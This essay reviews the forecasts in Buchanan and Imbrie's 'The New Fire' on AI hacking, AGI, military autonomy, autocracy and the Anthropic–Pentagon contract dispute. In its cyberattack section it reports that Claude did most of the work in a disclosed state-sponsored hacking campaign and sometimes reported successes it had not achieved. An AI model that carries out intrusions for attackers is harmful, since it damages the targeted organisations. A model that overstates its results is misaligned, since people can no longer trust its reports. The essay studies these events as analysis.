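Buchanan and Imbrie wrote that many of the most powerful cyberattacks in history were already "largely automated", and that new AI techniques could take the trend further. Such automation doesn't require AI, since a worm can copy itself from one computer to the next by following fixed instructions. The book's expectation concerned the parts of an attack that still needed skilled people. Voorhees reports that the book covers using AI to find vulnerabilities, automate attacks and deceive defenders.

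When Buchanan and Imbrie were writing, the main public demonstration of automated hacking was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas in 2016. Programs attacked one another's software and defended their own. Buchanan says that the programs could compete with each other but were "not nearly as good as the best humans", and that they didn't use machine learning. In government he argued for a new version, which DARPA ran in 2024 and 2025 as the AI Cyber Challenge.

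By late 2025 Buchanan could cite Big Sleep, a Google system that had found significant zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Google was also using AI to repair them. Buchanan warned against hype and said there was a long way to go, but saw no reason for progress to stop. He thinks finding a flaw is usually harder than exploiting it, so automating the search would ease the shortage of talented people, one of the main limits on hacking.

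The closest match to the book's expectation is the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that its own model, Claude, had done most of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude's reports sometimes included successes that it hadn't achieved, which limited how far the hackers could rely on it.

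This is good evidence that hackers have automated more of their work with AI. Outsiders can be less sure of the attribution to China, because it comes from the company whose product the hackers used. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, cited the paper as evidence for his view.

Buchanan expects AI to improve attack and defence roughly in parallel, so attackers may not have gained a lasting advantage. If developers could run a very good flaw-finder before releasing software, they would ship fewer exploitable flaws. He worries most about the transition, especially for old power systems and servers that nobody has updated for years. He is less worried about phones because their makers release security updates regularly.

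The book was right about automated attacks, but Buchanan now seems to accept much of Voorhees's complaint that it underrates AI in defence. In 2025 he said that defenders had already automated huge portions of their work, and that machine learning was even more fundamental to defence than to offence.

### Cassandras and capable machines

The failures that Buchanan and Imbrie describe in *The New Fire* support both of the Cassandras' beliefs, that AI is dangerous and that it is less useful than advertised. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants after it learned to discriminate against women. Police arrested innocent Black Americans because of false facial recognition matches. A system for identifying skin cancer learned to look for rulers, because dermatologists often measure the lesions that worry them.

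These systems were dangerous largely because they worked badly. A better skin cancer detector, for example, would base its diagnoses on the skin itself. If all of AI's dangers were like this, making the systems more capable would tend to make them safer, and someone who thought AI wasn't very useful would naturally also think it dangerous.

In March 2025, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein 2025), a New York Times podcast, Buchanan warned that "extraordinarily capable AI systems" would arrive within the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. People often call such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Buchanan defined as the ability to do almost any cognitive task a human can. He dislikes the term and wasn't sure that AI would quite meet the definition within four years, but he expected something like it.

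Because of that ability, he worried that more capable AI could find and exploit more software flaws, analyse more of what spies collect, and replace people in key parts of demanding jobs. He also feared that foreign governments would hack the AI companies to steal their work. All of these dangers could arise from AI that works well, and most would be smaller if it were useless or unreliable.

Klein had asked an OpenAI research tool for a report on the American constitution and party politics, and thought the result at least as good as the median report his producers could deliver in days. A tool that can do days of a skilled researcher's work in minutes is already hard to reconcile with the view that AI has little practical use. People at software companies had also predicted to him that humans would soon no longer write most code, perhaps by the end of 2026.

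Buchanan's forecast about AGI-like systems is still open, because Trump's term runs until January 2029. Critics at the time mostly disputed the timing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had declared AGI imminent "with too much certainty". Marcus agreed that it would matter a lot when it came. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) discussed the interview as part of an "AI hype cycle". Marcus's position differs from the Cassandras' doubts about usefulness, since a person can think AGI is decades away and still expect it to transform the world.

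The Cassandras' concern about systems that pursue the wrong goal has held up much better than their doubts about usefulness, and it becomes more serious as AI improves. A program that looks for rulers can misdiagnose a patient, but a doctor can check its answer. An agent that can write software and break into computers has many more ways to pursue a mistaken goal, and a person may find it harder to notice the mistake before it does damage. Bias and opacity also remain problems, though better performance doesn't necessarily make them worse.

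The book divides opinion into three camps partly by how useful people expect AI to be, so it has no good place for somebody who fears AI because they think it will be very capable. Such a person shares the Cassandras' alarm and the evangelists' expectations of what AI can do. Buchanan fits more easily among the warriors. He told Klein that he was "not an AI evangelist" and saw huge risks, but also that American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security. Someone who accepted his forecast could just as reasonably conclude that nobody should build these systems yet.

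## Military AI and the supposed advantage of autocracies

Buchanan and Imbrie wrote *The New Fire* partly to answer a common worry that AI will help autocracies at the expense of democracies. In the military version of this worry, AI will speed up combat until an army that waits for human decisions loses. Autocrats would hand over those decisions first because they have fewer scruples about letting machines kill. They can also order their technology companies to help, whereas companies in a democracy can refuse. Autocracies would therefore end up with the stronger armed forces.

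The best-known refusal concerned Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on the project, but thousands of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018 and the company decided not to renew the contract. Ringquist says that Buchanan and Imbrie contrast this episode with China's civil-military fusion, a policy that compels technology companies to serve the state. Voorhees says that they find an anti-military bias among many evangelists. In his summary, warriors argue that China will gain an advantage if it builds autonomous weapons and the United States doesn't, and Cassandras answer that nobody can manage the risks.

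Buchanan and Imbrie accept parts of the worry. They write that operating at human speed is "a surefire way to lose" in the combat that top military thinkers imagine, and Ringquist thinks they share the assumption about scruples. But they call the conclusion "too fatalistic" and argue that democracies can agree on norms for using AI and can bring it into their armed forces without giving up democratic values. Most importantly, in their view, democracies are good at innovation and so can influence how the technology develops.

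### Speed and autonomy in Ukraine and Gaza

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have moved towards autonomy, more because of jamming than because human reactions are slow. A pilot steers most small attack drones by radio, and the enemy can often cut the signal as the drone approaches. Both armies have therefore fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and flies the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so these drones aren't the kind of autonomous weapon that critics object to most.

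A few drones seem to go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select its own targets, using an Nvidia processor in a Chinese-made computer. The agency has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, and examining a captured drone doesn't show how often the Russians let it choose its targets. Activists say that drones have struck targets independently in some cases but that this capability hasn't been widely deployed, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise describes humans as still in control, "albeit very remotely".

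Buchanan and Imbrie were therefore right about the direction when they expected militaries to bring in an era of lethal autonomous weapons, but the change has been slower than the word "era" suggests. Drones can also transform a war without full autonomy. NPR describes the drones used in Sudan as semi-autonomous and cites a UN finding that they caused 80% of civilian deaths there in 2026.

Gaza provides better evidence for the claim about speed. The Israeli military has used software there to generate targets for people to approve. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its suggestions despite knowing that about 10% were wrong. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The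 Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved the strikes but had too little time to catch many of the mistakes. Buchanan and Imbrie describe a different problem, in which machines fight too quickly for people to take part. Lavender produced names faster than people could check them, but the army could have slowed down without losing a battle to a faster machine. A rule that only requires human approval wouldn't have done much to prevent these mistakes.

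### Scruples and American policy

These cases fit poorly with the assumption that democracies are more reluctant to give machines control. Israel built the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars without an operator choosing each one, and sold it to China in the 1990s. Ukraine has pursued autonomous guidance about as eagerly as Russia has. Whether a country is at war and how badly the enemy jams its drones seem to predict how readily it gives machines control better than whether it is a democracy.

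The United States has never banned autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, required that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to review many of them before development and again before use. This was a real constraint, and the Chinese government has published nothing as detailed. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive didn't require a person to approve each attack.

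American policy has since put more emphasis on speed and quantity. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that will buy drones and robots and deploy them across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said that Ukraine's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that armies need a system built to adapt. He plans to connect soldiers who use a drone more directly with the engineers who can change it. The new organisation would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

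*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. The command needs legislation from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't act.

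The command's stated mission is narrower than its name suggests. It is to supply "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap drones. Remotely piloted drones can do that. The plan is therefore good evidence that the United States wants many more drones, but weaker evidence that American commanders will let them choose whom to kill.

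### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

The proposal to let AI launch nuclear weapons, which Buchanan and Imbrie attribute to "some strategists", has made little progress. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The Lima statement supports Buchanan and Imbrie's hope for shared norms, and it is more impressive because it includes China, the main autocratic rival. But it is very limited. It isn't binding, and neither government can check that the other is complying. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that warns of an incoming attack. A president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning would have little time to check it, like the officers who reviewed Lavender's names.

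Governments have made less progress on conventional weapons. ABC News reports that on 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations towards an agreement to begin in 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for states to draft binding rules within a year. The compromise leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Decisions under the conference's parent treaty require consensus, so any of its 128 members can block them.

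According to NPR, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. NPR also lists Israel among the countries that had signalled reluctance to accept binding rules. The seven countries that had proposed launching negotiations, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, are all democracies, so democratic governments were on both sides of the dispute. None of the seven is a leading military power, while several of the countries resisting had advanced weapons programmes to protect.

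China's position doesn't fit the expected pattern well either. In 2022 it told the same UN forum that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

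Because the Geneva talks require consensus, democracies couldn't have forced binding rules through there even if they had been united. They could have started a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. Buchanan and Imbrie wrote only that democracies had the opportunity to develop shared norms, and the United States, the most powerful democracy, has so far chosen not to take that opportunity on autonomous weapons.

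### Companies after Project Maven

Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Other contractors, notably Palantir, took over, and the Maven Smart System now combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. In a September 2026 headline, Defense One described Maven as "becoming the Pentagon's everything app".

The leading AI companies then moved towards defence work, and the Pentagon didn't have to compel them:

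- OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and in December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.
- Anthropic has supported the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).
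- Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024.
- Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

OpenAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size in July. The refusal to do military work that Buchanan and Imbrie associate with evangelists had almost disappeared among the largest American developers within three years of the book's publication. Money and worry about China probably did more to change the companies' minds than any argument about ethics. Autocrats' power to compel companies to help looks less valuable when an elected government can buy similar help.

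### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon did try to pressure a company. Hegseth directed his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new language, but it refused.

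Amodei wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label the company a "supply chain risk". Officials had previously reserved that label for American adversaries. Hegseth carried out the threat. His department formally determined on 3 March that Claude was such a risk, and on 6 March it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

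Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. It objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it a violation of fundamental rights. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because, it said, today's models aren't reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic didn't object to autonomous killing in itself.

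The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for anything the law allows. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military, not to any private company, and that his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude was doing for the military. The two sides disagreed about who sets the limits in two areas where, as far as Anthropic knew, its terms had not affected any mission.

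Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

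Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

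The dispute fits badly into the book's division between evangelists and warriors. Anthropic wanted its technology to serve national security, so it was on the warriors' side of the argument over Maven, but like the Cassandras, it doubted whether AI can be trusted with a weapon. The two sides agreed that the military should use AI and argued mostly about reliability and legal authority, a disagreement that the three camps don't help much to explain.

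The dispute also complicates the contrast with China. The American government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, and an appeals court has so far allowed part of the punishment. But the company could refuse publicly, sue and win in one court, and it kept its other customers. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI soon after the talks failed. A democracy with several capable suppliers can lose one without losing access to AI, though the Pentagon may still have given up the model best suited to some tasks.

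### Surveillance at home

Another worry about autocracies is that rulers will use AI to crush dissent at home. The evidence on this point is less favorable to Buchanan and Imbrie. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their areas. They also found that good weather, which usually brings more people out to protest, did so less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

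They also found that the companies that won these contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers. This challenges Buchanan and Imbrie's view that innovation is mainly a democratic strength, because repression created a market that helped Chinese companies innovate. However, the study covers only facial recognition in China. Facial recognition depends heavily on data that the state can supply, so the same advantage may not carry over to language models.

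Democracies have also helped spread these tools. A 2022 report from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, found that companies from both China and democracies were selling surveillance systems around the world, according to a summary in Democracy Digest. The report described China as the worst case but identified risks under every type of government, particularly in countries that mix democratic and autocratic features. Anthropic's exception for mass domestic surveillance suggests that these risks extend to the United States.

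### Buchanan's later emphasis on adoption

Buchanan has since become more worried about whether democracies will use AI well than about whether they can invent it. On ChinaTalk he compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War without working out how best to use it. The Germans had worked that out by the start of the Second World War. He said he was "deathly afraid" that American companies would invent AI and other countries would discover how to turn it into a military advantage.

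He divided competition with China into three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and adopting them for national security. Compute helps most with the first, and he thought the United States could win there and still fall behind. He wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear power in the American navy. That would mean getting new models into classified work soon after release and redesigning the work around them, much as factory owners had to rebuild their plants for electricity. He said he had never worked in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency and couldn't be very confident about what was holding them back.

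The history of the tank supports his point about adoption. In 1940 the French had at least as many tanks as the Germans, many with thicker armour, but the Germans had more radios and concentrated their tanks in fast-moving divisions. The rest of the war makes the comparison less useful as a guide to AI. Germany lost to countries that built far more tanks, including Stalin's Soviet Union. Its early lead in tactics didn't make up for a large disadvantage in production, and neither democracies nor autocracies were consistently better at adoption or production.

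In their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, Buchanan and Collins warned that the limits of the American approach to developing AI could "erode—and perhaps even end—U.S. dominance". They also wrote *The Bitter Struggle*, which Penguin Random House listed for 10 November 2026. According to the publisher's description, democracies must achieve preeminence in AI, but after inventing it they must also deploy it, "and so far, they are failing". The description places the greatest difficulty inside democracies, where governments will have to trade liberty against security and caution against speed.

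This emphasis is less hopeful than that of *The New Fire*, which presented innovation as democracies' most important advantage. Buchanan and Imbrie wrote in 2022 that democracies could bring AI into their armed forces. The description of the new book treats this as something democracies haven't managed, which doesn't contradict the earlier claim.

"Failing" seems too strong for the United States if the test is whether its military uses advanced models at all. The military was using Claude for operational planning by early 2026, and Amodei worried that removing it would deprive soldiers of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Buchanan could fairly answer that adding a model to existing work is much easier than redesigning the work. It is harder to establish whether autocracies are doing better, because the Chinese armed forces, the most important comparison, haven't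 fought a major war since 1979 and disclose little about how they use AI.
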